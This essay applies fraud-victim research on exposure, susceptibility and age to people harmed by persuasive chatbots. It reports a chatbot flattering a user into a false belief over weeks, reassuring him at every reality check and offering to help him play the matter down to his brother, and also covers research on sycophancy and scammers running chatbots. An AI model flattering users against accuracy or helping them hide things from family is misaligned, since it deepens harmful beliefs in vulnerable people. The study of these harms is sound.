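# What research on fraud victims says about who is vulnerable to persuasive AI

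## What it means to be vulnerable to a scam or a chatbot

Fraud victimology is the empirical study of who gets defrauded, how it happens and how it affects them. Researchers have studied these questions for decades using surveys, complaint records and interviews. Persuasive AI is a much newer subject. The term covers any chatbot that changes what people believe or do, whether or not anyone designed it to. Some people have been harmed through long conversations with such chatbots, but researchers know far less about them than about scam victims. Borrowing from fraud research is therefore appealing but also difficult, as two cases show.

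Margaret Loke, a widow in her seventies in San Jose, California, lost nearly $1 million to a man she never met. The scam was romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an intimate relationship online over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Pig butchering* (Sierra and Koury, 2025) describes how a friend introduced her on Facebook to "Ed", who wrote to her every morning, called her "honey" and insisted that they keep the romance secret. Then he showed her a cryptocurrency site. She put in $15,000, and the screen showed a quick profit. She went on to transfer $120,000, $490,000 and $62,000 from her retirement account, and then $300,000 that she had borrowed against her home. When she wanted to cash out, the account froze and Ed demanded another million. Loke asked ChatGPT about it, and it answered that this was a scam and that she should go to the police.

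In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times analysis of his transcript, describes the conversation that followed. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and the chatbot called this "incredibly insightful". Over 21 days and some 300 hours, the remark grew into a theory that he believed could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and the chatbot reassured him each time. On its advice, he wrote to the US National Security Agency. He stopped believing the theory when he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. Milton (2026)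 reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks had earlier presented the theory to Gemini in a leading way, and Gemini had responded with talk of historic genius.

Brooks felt he had fallen for a scam. Can research on people like Loke help predict who will end up like Brooks?

### Exposure, engagement, compliance and loss

In everyday speech, "vulnerable" can describe someone whom scammers often call or someone who tends to believe them. Fraud research needs to distinguish the two, and can do so by dividing a scam into four stages. Exposure means that an attempt reaches the person. Engagement means that the person responds, for example by answering or continuing the conversation. Compliance means that the person does what the persuader asks, such as paying or giving personal data. Loss is the harm itself, which researchers also call victimization. The number of stages is a matter of convention.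 Dove's *Introduction* uses three, and the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education body, treats responding and losing money as separate outcomes.

Most scams fail at some stage. For *Exposed to Scams* (2019), DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Of these, 47 percent had not engaged, 30 percent had engaged without losing money, and 23 percent had lost money. Even someone about to pay may still be stopped. Among those who engaged and said that a bank, shop or other organisation had tried to intervene, 51 percent lost no money.

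A person can also comply with a scam without believing it. Fortune's *I want to cry, I want to vomit* (2026) describes Jean Booth, aged 43, who lost $90,000 to an online boyfriend over 237 days. She knew in the back of her mind that he did not exist, and everyone in her life had warned her, but she kept sending money.

Susceptibility is the chance that a person complies once exposed. Leaving aside the few who comply and get their money back, the relation between the terms is

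victimization ≈ exposure × susceptibility

and the survey by DeLiema and colleagues supplies figures to put into it, with the share who lost money standing in for susceptibility. Scammers had reached 553 of the respondents by telephone, and 11 percent of those lost money. Another 123 had met the scam on a website, and 50 percent of those lost money:

telephone: 553 × 0.11 ≈ 61 victims; website: 123 × 0.50 ≈ 62 victims

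The two totals are practically equal, for opposite reasons. The telephone reached many people and persuaded few of them, while the websites reached few and persuaded half. Anyone who looked only at the victims would conclude that the two channels were equally dangerous. The same can happen with groups of people: one group may hang up on a hundred callers for every one it believes and still produce as many victims as a group that scammers seldom call. (These are figures for people who took the trouble to file a report, so they say nothing about rates in the general population.)

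Another reason the formula is only approximate is that it treats exposure and susceptibility as separate quantities, while professional scammers work to connect them. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations. They learned that operators screen targets early, for money and for signs such as loneliness, and drop the unpromising ones. The people most likely to comply therefore get the longest exposure.

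Exposure to scams, in the loosest sense, is close to universal. In a poll reported in Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026), 98 percent of Americans suspected that scammers had targeted them, and three in ten said they had lost money or information. If nearly everyone has met a scam, exposure alone cannot distinguish victims from other people, though its amount and kind still might. For chatbots, exposure means whether someone uses one and for how long. The amount varies enormously. Brooks's total comes to fourteen hours a day, far more than most people spend. Chatbot users also largely control their own exposure, because a conversation usually begins when they type something, whereas a scam call arrives uninvited. This makes exposure to a chatbot hard to distinguish from engagement with it.

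### Three situations that "persuasive AI" covers

A criminal may use a chatbot to run a scam. Someone may instruct a chatbot to argue for a position. Or an ordinary assistant may, without any such instruction, agree with its user until the user firmly holds a false belief. A scam involves an offender, a request and a loss, and their roles differ across these three cases.

| Situation | Offender | Request | Loss |
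|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a chatbot to run a scam | The criminal | Money, data or access | Money, and the relationship the victim believed in |
| Someone instructs a chatbot to argue | Whoever wrote the instruction, if the aim is harmful | A change of mind, or an act such as a vote or a purchase | Unclear; none if the new belief is true |
| An ordinary assistant agrees with its user | Nobody, or arguably the developer | Often none; sometimes suggestions that follow from the belief | Time, sleep, work, relationships, health, sometimes money |

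A criminal who uses a chatbot to deceive someone is still committing fraud. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes scam centres in Myanmar where workers already use software built on American AI models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini; one worker chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Gressel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could build trust on its own. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with a chatbot and a human operator, believing both were people. They trusted the chatbot more and complied with 46 percent of its requests, against 18 percent of the human operator's. The sample is small, but the result gives no reason to think that victims are safer with a chatbot. The findings on fraud victims should apply most directly to this situation, because the only difference is who writes the messages.

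It is harder to tell whether persuasion is harmful when it comes from a chatbot instructed to argue than when it comes from a scam. The person behind the chatbot may be a campaigner, an advertiser or a researcher running an experiment, and the argument may be sound. Someone who gives up a false belief after hearing good evidence has done what the persuader wanted but has lost nothing. We therefore can't judge harm from a high rate of persuasion without knowing what the chatbot was arguing for.

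In Brooks's case, the assistant merely agreed with him. Such cases depend on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Milton reports that in one stretch of more than 200 messages from Brooks's transcript, the chatbot agreed with him unwaveringly in 86 percent of its replies. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy to the way developers train these systems. People rate a model's answers, training pushes the model towards answers that earn good ratings, and people often give good ratings to answers that agree with them. Developers can adjust this tendency. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an especially flattering update of ChatGPT within days in spring 2025. It also describes a test of five chatbots from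 early 2026 in which three validated a simulated user's delusions and two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, grew safer as the conversation became more disturbing. A person's exposure therefore depends partly on which chatbot they use, much as a fraud victim's depends on the type of scam.

Chandra and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of how people can become convinced of something when nobody is trying to convince them. A simulated user starts with even odds on two answers to a question, one true and one false. In each round she voices one of them, more often the one she currently favours. A sycophantic bot replies with whatever piece of evidence, real or invented, will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced. She then updates her belief exactly as probability theory requires, assuming that the bot is impartial. This makes her slightly more likely to voice the same opinion in the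 next round. When the bot was sycophantic in all 100 rounds, half of the simulated users came to hold the false answer with 99 percent confidence. Almost none did with an impartial bot. The sycophantic bot was not set up to favour either answer, so the false certainty came from the repeated exchange.

This user makes no errors of logic, and her only mistake is to trust the bot. If the model is even roughly right, people can come to harm without any defect in their reasoning. The model cannot show who is most at risk, because its users are all alike, although Chandra and colleagues note that a user who starts out leaning towards the truth is less likely to go wrong.

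It is less clear who the offender is when a chatbot misleads someone. Brooks has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". A member of OpenAI's safety staff told the New York Times that the company wants people to return regularly but does not want them to chat for hours. Whatever the court decides, a firm can profit from return visits without its customers being wrong, whereas Ed needed Loke to be wrong.

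### What might carry over from fraud, and what might not

In both cases, trust came well before anything that called for it. Ed started with good-morning messages. Brooks had used ChatGPT for years to find recipes, to ask whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog and to talk through his divorce, and he says his trust grew because the answers seemed right. The neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak and his colleagues, whose work the Pulitzer Center article summarises, find that this is a common path, from practical questions to trust, then to personal or philosophical subjects, and finally to a loop of validation.

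After that, much of the influence comes from repeated contact. Booth and her invented boyfriend exchanged 10,449 messages over 237 days, about 44 a day. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and their logs average more than 20,000 messages each. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship, a pattern similar to that of romance scams.

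Secrecy also appears in both the scam and the chatbot cases. Ed demanded it. After the chatbot suggested that a security agency was probably watching him, Brooks texted a friend to forget everything he had said. When his brother told him that he seemed manic, he began to play the matter down, and the chatbot offered to help him write a tamer version for his brother. Another user, James, spent $900 on a computer to free a chatbot that he believed was alive. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he described this as "a top secret mission between me and the bot". DeLiema and colleagues found that, among people who engaged with a scammer, those who discussed the offer with nobody were more likely to lose money. Brooks's case doesn't fit that finding neatly, because talking to somebody helps only if that person is sceptical,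 and the four old friends he sent screenshots to at the start were delighted.

In both cases, commitment also grew. Each of Loke's transfers made it harder to admit that the earlier ones had gone to a thief. Brooks spent only $20 a month on a subscription, but by the second week he had warned government agencies and presented himself on LinkedIn as a security researcher, so backing out would have been humiliating. If trust, repetition, secrecy and commitment cause the harm in both settings, the traits that leave people open to them in a scam ought to matter with a chatbot too.

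A scammer chooses whom to pursue, while an ordinary AI assistant does not. Some of what fraud data show about victims may therefore reflect scammers' choices. If widows with retirement savings appear often among the victims of romance-baiting, one reason may be that criminals look for them. A risk factor of that kind would not apply to people using an ordinary assistant.

The missing payment also makes Brooks's harm much harder to measure than a fraud loss, which researchers can count because it has a date and an amount. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his conversation saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, while the therapist who treated him afterwards did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. On either view, his case fits the term "chatbot-reinforced belief", a false or unfounded belief that grows firmer or more elaborate through conversations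 with a chatbot. Only on the psychiatrist's view does it fit "AI-associated delusion", the term for such a belief when it reaches clinical severity. Joe Alary, whom Milton also interviewed, did lose money, spending more than $25,000 on computing equipment during a five-month spiral, but no fraud survey would count him because he spent it in shops.

Finally, the belief often starts with the user. Ed's investment site was his own idea. Brooks made the remark about four dimensions himself, although the chatbot proposed applying the theory to cryptography. Moore and colleagues likewise describe delusions that user and chatbot often built together. This makes prevention harder, because people can learn to recognise a scam's script, but a belief built from one person's own hopes has no standard script to warn others about. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 9 percent of those who had heard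 of the scam beforehand lost money, against 34 percent of those who had not. One could still warn users about flattery in general. When Chandra and colleagues gave their simulated user full knowledge that the bot might be sycophantic, she went wrong less often but was not immune.

If a study finds that lonely people lose more to scams, the reason could be that scammers target them more often, or that they are more likely to comply once targeted. Only the second explanation could tell us much about a chatbot that doesn't seek people out, and a list of victims isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

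## What each kind of fraud data can show

Evidence about fraud victims comes from surveys, complaints, offenders' records, susceptibility questionnaires and scams that researchers stage. Findings about who is vulnerable often differ between these sources because they measure different stages between exposure and loss, and leave out different people.

### Surveys of the population

Surveys can include victims who never complained to anyone, so they are the best guide to how common fraud is. Most count losses but seldom record how many attempts a respondent turned down, so they can't separate how susceptible people are from how often they are targeted.

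In late 2017 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics surveyed about 51,200 adults about seven types of fraud. It counted as victims only those who had lost money in the previous twelve months and had not got it back. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* (2024), 1.33 percent of people aged 60 or over met this definition, compared with 1.21 percent of younger adults. The difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

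Other studies put the rate for older Americans much higher. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Burnes, Henderson and colleagues pooled the results of 12 studies covering 41,711 people. As *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* recounts, they estimated that 5.4 percent of older adults, or about one in 18, experience fraud within a year. The estimate is for cognitively intact people living in the community, so it is a poor guide to the rate among people with dementia. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) point out that all 12 studies relied on interviews and carried a moderate to high risk of bias, meaning that their methods could have distorted the results.

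Burnes and colleagues also gave an overall figure, which takes in studies that asked about periods of up to five years. It was 5.6 percent, hardly more than the one-year figure. If everyone ran a fresh 5.4 percent risk each year, the share with at least one fraud in five years would be far larger:

1 − (1 − 0.054)⁵ ≈ 0.24, or 24 percent

Part of the shortfall arises because the overall figure still includes the one-year studies and because some people are victims repeatedly. But forgetting would have the same effect, and an interviewer can't tell when someone has forgotten a fraud.

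Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 1.33 and 5.4 percent. For instance, the 2017 count excluded anyone who got a refund. By contrast, the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American panel, leaves the definition to its participants, who say whether they have been a victim of fraud in the past five years. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, found that the share answering yes rose from 5.0 percent in 2008 to 10.2 percent in 2022. They warn that some people may have counted failed attempts. If so, part of the increase reflects greater exposure to fraud attempts.

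Shame, by contrast, causes surveys to miss victims. Henninger, Rorie and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Older Adults Who Have Experienced Fraud*, surveyed 100 older victims, one of whom had been suicidal for months and had never told the family, not even an only child. Such a person is unlikely to tell a survey interviewer. Even these 100 were unusually open about what had happened, since an organisation that runs support groups had recruited heavily among its clients, and 66 percent of the respondents had received peer support. Surveys also miss victims who never found out about the fraud. For example, someone who gave $30 to a fake charity may still believe the money went to a good cause.

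Surveys undercount fraud because some victims are ashamed, forget, or never realise they were defrauded. Groups can still be compared if they are undercounted to the same degree, but they may not be. Yu and colleagues suggest that older people have an extra reason to stay silent, since admitting they were defrauded might make relatives doubt their judgement and lead to a loss of independence. The similar figures of 1.33 and 1.21 percent could therefore hide a real difference.

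### Complaints to the authorities

People complain about a fraud only if they notice it and think reporting it is worth the trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, collects such complaints. Its annual report on older consumers, FTC (2025), cites research in which only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Those who do complain tend to have lost more. In the 2017 survey, 13 percent of older victims who had lost $1,270 or less told the police, compared with 47 percent of those who had lost more. Complaint files also include many failed attempts, so they count people who were only targeted along with people who lost money.

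The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the newest full figures by age and covers complaints about all kinds of internet crime. The last column below shows losses divided by complaints.

| Age | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
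| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People aged 60 and over filed the most complaints, but their band also covers more than one decade of life. A fairer comparison needs the number of people in each group. The 2017 survey implies about 70 million Americans aged 60 or over and 174 million aged 18 to 59, which gives a rough rate:

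60 and over: 201,266 ÷ 70 million ≈ 2.9 complaints per 1,000 people

20 to 59: 557,248 ÷ 174 million ≈ 3.2 complaints per 1,000 people

The older population has grown since 2017, so its true rate is even lower. Older Americans therefore complained to the FBI slightly less often per head than younger adults did, but their average complaint involved more than twice as much money ($38,500, against $16,000 for those aged 20 to 59). However, almost 219,000 complaints, more than a fifth of the total, did not include an age. If most of those came from older people, older Americans would have the higher complaint rate.

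Dollar losses depend on how much a person had to lose. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, notes that baby boomers hold about 51 percent of American wealth and millennials 11 percent. A 25-year-old with $5,000 in the bank can't lose $500,000, however persuasive the scammer. A small share of victims also accounts for most of the money lost. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to the FTC in 2025, up from $2.4 billion the year before. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) adds that 70 percent of the 2025 total came from the 6,769 people who lost $100,000 or more, who were 6 percent of older victims.

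The two agencies' totals for the same age group and year, $7.7 billion and $3 billion, differ by a factor of more than two. The FTC's data also lack the victim's age for more than half of reported losses. *New FBI Report*, from AARP, the American association for older people, gives the FTC's total for 2025 as $15.9 billion, of which people aged 50 and over reported $4.3 billion and younger adults $2.3 billion. When the FTC tried to allow for unreported fraud, it estimated that older adults lost between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. The range is so wide because, as the agency admits, nobody understands well how often large losses go unreported.

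The FTC's analysis of complaints from 2024 separates people who lost money from those who only spotted a scam. Adjusted for population size, people aged 60 and over were less likely than younger adults to report losing money and much more likely to report a fraud without a loss. About 74 percent of their fraud reports mentioned no loss. Those who did lose money lost more than younger adults, with a median loss of $900, and $1,650 among people aged 80 and over. The agency suggests that older people may be better at avoiding a loss or may be more willing to report a near miss, but its data can't show which explanation is right.

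DeLiema and Witt (2022), in *RISK FACTORS AND IMPACT OF FINANCIAL FRAUD ON OLDER ADULTS*, used the same database to compare complainants who had lost money with those who had not. Older people were less likely to have lost money than those aged 30 and under. People in disadvantaged neighbourhoods were more likely to have lost money, as were Black and Hispanic consumers. This comparison comes closer to measuring susceptibility, because everyone in it had encountered a scam, but it still depends on who reports. If young people complain only after losing money, while retired people also report the calls they hung up on, the young will look more susceptible than they are.

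Reports filed by relatives also affect the data. Someone else filed about 16 percent of the FTC reports about people aged 80 and over, compared with 2 to 3 percent for people in their twenties to fifties. The median loss in the reports others filed for the oldest group was $6,000. A daughter who finds a large transfer in her father's bank statement is likely to report it, but she may never hear of a small one.

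Complaint data are an even weaker guide to the part AI plays in scams. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, but victims can mention AI only if they noticed it, and a well-written message from a chatbot looks like one from a person.

### Records seized from offenders

Scammers keep lists of people who have paid them. When investigators seize these lists, researchers can identify victims without relying on their memory or candour. The lists include people who still believe their prize is coming.

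*Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of four criminal enterprises that sent scam letters between 2000 and 2018. Some letters came from a supposed psychic who offered to tell the reader's future for a small payment. Others announced a lottery or sweepstakes win and requested a fee. After removing duplicates, the researchers had records of nearly one million American victims, including their ages and how many times each had paid. They estimated the chance that a victim would pay again, taking earlier payments into account.

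Victims in their seventies and eighties had a 9 percent higher risk of another payment than victims in their fifties, and those in their twenties had a 24 percent lower risk. These figures are relative, so if 50 of every 100 victims in their fifties paid again within some period, about 53 of every 100 in their seventies would. People in their seventies and eighties were also more likely than those under 50 to fall for both kinds of letter. Older victims did not pay again sooner, though the researchers had expected them to.

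The records measure compliance and loss among people who had already paid at least once. They leave out everyone who threw the first letter away, so they can't show which age group was most likely to believe it. They also don't establish why older victims paid more often. Scammers have good reason to keep writing to someone who pays, so older victims may have paid again more often partly because they received more letters. The rate may be low among people in their twenties because they move house often and don't receive letters sent to an old address.

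Complaint figures don't show this kind of repetition. A woman who sends a psychic $40 every month for years may appear in a complaint file once or not at all.

### Questionnaires on susceptibility

A susceptibility questionnaire doesn't measure any of the four stages directly. Respondents describe their attitudes or circumstances, and researchers hope the score predicts who will comply with a scam. Respondents may describe themselves as warier than they are. To test the score, researchers need to record it first and then see who complies.

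Leguizamon and colleagues used a six-item scale of perceived financial vulnerability, which covers people's awareness of their finances and their worries about them. Members of the Health and Retirement Study completed it in 2018, and 304 of them later said whether they had been victims of fraud. The researchers left out anyone whose fraud dated from before 2018. By 2022, 12 of the 96 people with the highest scores (12.5 percent) had reported a fraud, compared with 5 of the 105 in the middle and 2 of the 103 with the lowest scores (1.9 percent). Age, sex, education and income did not predict who reported a fraud.

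This is better evidence than most because the score came before the fraud. It is still limited, because there were only 19 cases and three or four different answers would have changed the percentages noticeably. The base rate, meaning the share of the whole group who reported fraud whatever their score, was 6.25 percent. The rate among the 96 high scorers was double that, but 84 of them reported no fraud.

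Past fraud may also have affected the scores. The 2022 question covered only the previous five years, so the sample could include someone who had lost money in 2012 and had felt financially insecure ever since. The panel also did not record fraud attempts, so a high score may be associated with more exposure to fraud rather than greater susceptibility.

### A simulated scam

Researchers can measure compliance directly by running a scam themselves and watching what people do. They know exactly whom they contacted and don't need to rely on anyone's memory. Yu and colleagues did this with the FINRA Foundation in late 2021. Their participants belonged to the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a Chicago-area study whose members take cognitive tests every year, so the researchers already knew a great deal about each person.

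Researchers invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and used its name to contact 644 people with a mean age of 85.6. Each person was sent two letters about a possible breach of an account connected with Social Security and Medicare, the American public pension and health insurance schemes. The letters gave a telephone number and a website for confirming personal details. The 223 people with an email address on file were also sent the message by email, and 8 of them clicked the link. A live agent tried to telephone each of the 644 people twice. Participants did not know they were in an experiment. An ethics board had approved the deception on condition that the researchers explained it afterwards, but the pandemic delayed that explanation.

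The results are based on telephone conversations with 203 people, of whom 186 answered a call and 17 rang the number themselves. The other 441 participants (68.5 percent) did neither. Of those who spoke to the agent, 97 (15.1 percent of all participants) were sceptical. They asked what the task force was, questioned the caller's motives or refused to give information. The remaining 106 (16.4 percent) "converted", meaning that they went along with the agent without scepticism or gave personal information.

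How susceptible were these people? The answer depends on the denominator:

106 of the 644 people contacted ≈ 16 percent

106 of the 203 people who spoke to the agent ≈ 52 percent

Both figures are correct. The lower one is the share of people on a list of names whom a scammer could expect to convert. The higher one is the chance that a person converts once a conversation has begun, which is the better comparison for a chatbot because its users have already started talking. Of the 17 people who called the number themselves, 12 (71 percent) converted, but that sample is too small to support strong conclusions.

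The conversion category, however, included people who gave away nothing but did not object, and they made up about a quarter of the 106. About 12 percent of all participants, or roughly 77 people, gave personal information, which is 38 percent of those who spoke to the agent. Close to 5 percent of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, which a thief could use.

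Yu and colleagues then compared what they knew about the three groups:

| Characteristic | No contact (441) | Sceptical (97) | Converted (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam awareness, 1 to 7 (higher means less wary) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Financial literacy, percent correct | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Cognition, standard units | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Mean age | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
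| Loneliness score | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Trust score | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| Financial fragility | 5.1% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| Earlier fraud, by their own account | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

The clearest result was for scam awareness, a questionnaire score for how wary a person is of common scam approaches. People who converted scored lower than both the sceptics and the people who never spoke to the agent. The sceptics scored highest on financial knowledge, 7.2 percentage points above the people who converted.

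The results on cognition are easier to misread, because the reliable difference was between the sceptics and the people who never picked up. The sceptics scored higher than those who converted, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that people with severe impairment may be unable to respond to any approach, honest or not, which would protect them from this scam without making them harder to persuade. When the researchers left out the 82 participants with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically reliable, and only the difference in scam awareness remained.

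Age, loneliness, trust and financial fragility (being unable to meet a sudden expense from savings or other means) did not differ reliably between the groups, but this doesn't show that they never matter. Everyone in the study was old, so it can't compare the old with the young. Only 27 participants were financially fragile, 6 of whom converted, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Loneliness may also matter much more in a romance scam that lasts months than in one short call from a supposed official.

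The last row of the table matters for every survey of victims. People who converted were no more likely than the others to report an earlier fraud. Their rate, 6.7 percent, was the lowest of the three groups, although the differences could be due to chance. A researcher relying on self-reports would have identified the sceptics as the vulnerable group. Some sceptics may have learned from a bad experience, and some people who converted may have been defrauded before and forgotten it, or never known. Either way, surveys that ask who has lost money identify a different group from the people who go along with the next caller.

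The sample was 92 percent white and 78 percent female, with 16 years of education on average, and the agent used none of the pressure that real scammers apply. For both reasons, Yu and colleagues think the true rates are higher. The comparison between groups also has a weakness, because people fell into the no-contact group for different reasons. Some may have screened their calls out of caution, and others may have been away from the phone. Only the 203 people who heard the agent had a chance to believe or doubt her, so a study of susceptibility should compare the sceptics with those who converted, about a hundred people in each group. The researchers also compared the groups on some twenty characteristics without adjusting one for another, so they can't tell whether low scam awareness led people to comply or merely accompanied something else that did.

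### Four checks for a claim that a group is vulnerable

*The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, repeats a magazine's claim that Americans over 65 were an eighth of the population but up to a third of consumer fraud victims. It adds that survey data do not support the idea that older people are especially vulnerable. Claims like the magazine's are common, and four questions help judge them.

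1. Which stage does the figure measure? "Victims" may be people who lost money, people who complained or people who received a suspicious call. A group can lead on one count and trail on another, as older Americans do with dollars lost and complaints per head.

2. Compared with whom? In the 2017 survey, 22 percent of victims aged 60 or over were widowed, against 8 percent of victims of all ages. That sounds like a risk factor until one remembers that older people are more often widowed anyway. The useful comparison is with people of the same age who lost nothing.

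3. Among how many exposed? The Chicago experiment yields 16 or 52 percent from the same 106 people. A count of victims without a count of attempts yields neither.

4. Did anyone measure the trait before the harm? Fraud can leave people poorer, ashamed and cut off from their families, so a survey of victims may find loneliness that the scam itself produced. The same goes for chatbots: someone who has fallen out with friends over a theory that a chatbot encouraged will score as lonely too.

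## Age and cognitive ability

Population surveys do not support the claim that older people make up the vast majority of fraud victims, but most people imagine the typical victim as old. Toomey (2023), in *The Age of Fraud*, cites a survey in which 98 percent of respondents considered older people susceptible to scams, although only one in ten of the older respondents thought they could be scammed themselves. Researchers have often shared the belief that the typical victim is old. Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, started from the premise that older people "comprise the vast majority of fraud victims".

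The claim that older people are defrauded more often needs to be tested separately from the claim that mental decline is the reason, because a person of 80 may have a sound mind and a person of 25 may have a poor memory and little self-restraint.

The belief that older people are more vulnerable to fraud is usually supported with laboratory findings that memory for past events weakens with age and that older people accept more misinformation. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* explains that a swindler could exploit this by telling someone that they forgot to pay. Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014), in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence*, accepted that such changes could make older people more vulnerable, but not that they lead to more fraud. They argued that everyday life may offer protection that experiments leave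 out. Older people have more experience, and their goals, way of life, income, shopping habits and appetite for risk differ from those of younger people. Older people are also better than younger people at remembering to carry out intended tasks in daily life, although they do worse on laboratory tests of this ability.

Some of these protective factors reduce susceptibility and others reduce exposure. Experience may make a person less likely to believe an offer, while someone who buys little and avoids risky investments meets fewer dishonest sellers. Only lower susceptibility would protect an older person already talking to a chatbot.

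Ross and colleagues reviewed the data on all consumer frauds together, and older people appeared to be victims less often than other adults. But the reviewers did not fully trust the surveys, and thought it premature to conclude that older people are victims either more or less often. Ten years later, Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, still saw no consensus.

### How old and young respond to scams

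A fair comparison of age groups requires asking both about the same scams over the same period. Toomey did this in spring 2021 with 364 people aged 65 or over, whose average age was just under 70, and 388 people aged 25 to 35. He asked about any scams they had encountered, including four from the COVID-19 pandemic: an offer to jump the vaccine queue for money, a demand for details before the government would release a relief payment, an unapproved treatment or test, and a message that a bank account was locked. People who had been approached by a scammer then said whether they had clicked a link, paid or given personal information. Toomey calls all three responses engagement, although paying and giving information are already compliance.

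Four percent of the older group had engaged with a scam, against 12 percent of the younger group. Scammers had reached about half of each group, so exposure does not explain the gap. Among those reached, 7 percent of the older people and 19 percent of the younger people engaged.

| Scam | Aged 65 and over: engaged / approached | Aged 25 to 35: engaged / approached |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine queue | 3 / 16 (19%) | 23 / 60 (38%) |
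| Relief payment | 0 / 15 | 8 / 60 (13%) |
| Treatment or test | 0 / 17 | 6 / 36 (17%) |
| Locked account | 0 / 107 | 6 / 71 (8%) |
| Any other scam | 11 / 118 (9%) | 15 / 88 (17%) |
| All scams | 14 / 195 (7%) | 46 / 236 (19%) |

(Toomey gives the number of younger people approached as 236 in one place and 206 in another. With the smaller number, their rate is 22 percent.)

The gap is less certain for scams other than the four pandemic ones. For these other scams, the difference between 9 and 17 percent could be due to chance, and they account for 11 of the 14 older people who engaged with any scam.

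Toomey also adjusted for education, financial stability, trust, mental health, and fear of fraud and of the virus. Each additional year of age still went with odds of engaging that were about 2.4 percent lower. Over the 39 years between the average ages of the two groups, this compounds to

0.976³⁹ ≈ 0.39

so a 70-year-old had roughly 40 percent of the odds of a 31-year-old who was otherwise similar.

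One explanation he offers is that warnings work. Newspapers, banks and AARP have told older Americans about scams for years, and several of his older participants described rules they followed, such as never clicking on a link from an unknown sender. Following such a rule takes little memory or quick reasoning, so it could protect someone whose test scores are falling. Younger participants more often mentioned a friend who had happened to warn them.

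The study's main weakness is its recruitment. Toomey found his participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, websites that pay people to do small online tasks. A 70-year-old who uses these sites is likely to be healthy, well educated and comfortable with computers. People over 80 rarely sign up, and people with dementia would almost never do so. The study therefore compares younger adults with older adults who are probably better than most people their age at recognising an online scam. The vaccine scam may also have appealed more to younger people, who had to wait longer for a dose.

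An experiment by Mueller and colleagues, which Toomey describes, has the same weakness. They showed investment-fraud pitches to 281 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, and the older participants were less susceptible. The older group scored about as well as the younger group on cognitive ability, which suggests that they were not typical of older people. They also scored higher on emotional intelligence, which was associated with lower susceptibility.

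Other surveys differ on which age group is most vulnerable. Official figures for England and Wales in the year to March 2016, also cited by Toomey, show a peak in middle age, with 7.9 percent of people aged 45 to 54 having been victims of fraud, compared with 5.0 percent of those aged 16 to 24 and 4.0 percent of those aged 75 and over. Button, Karagiannopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Extended editorial*, report that the rates for people over 65 have since kept rising, while those for other ages have been fairly stable apart from a jump during the pandemic. In a 2013 American survey for the FINRA Foundation, older people who had received a fraudulent offer were 34 percent more likely to have lost money than people in their forties. However, older people have had more years in which to encounter scams, so surveys covering a whole lifetime will tend to make them look more vulnerable.

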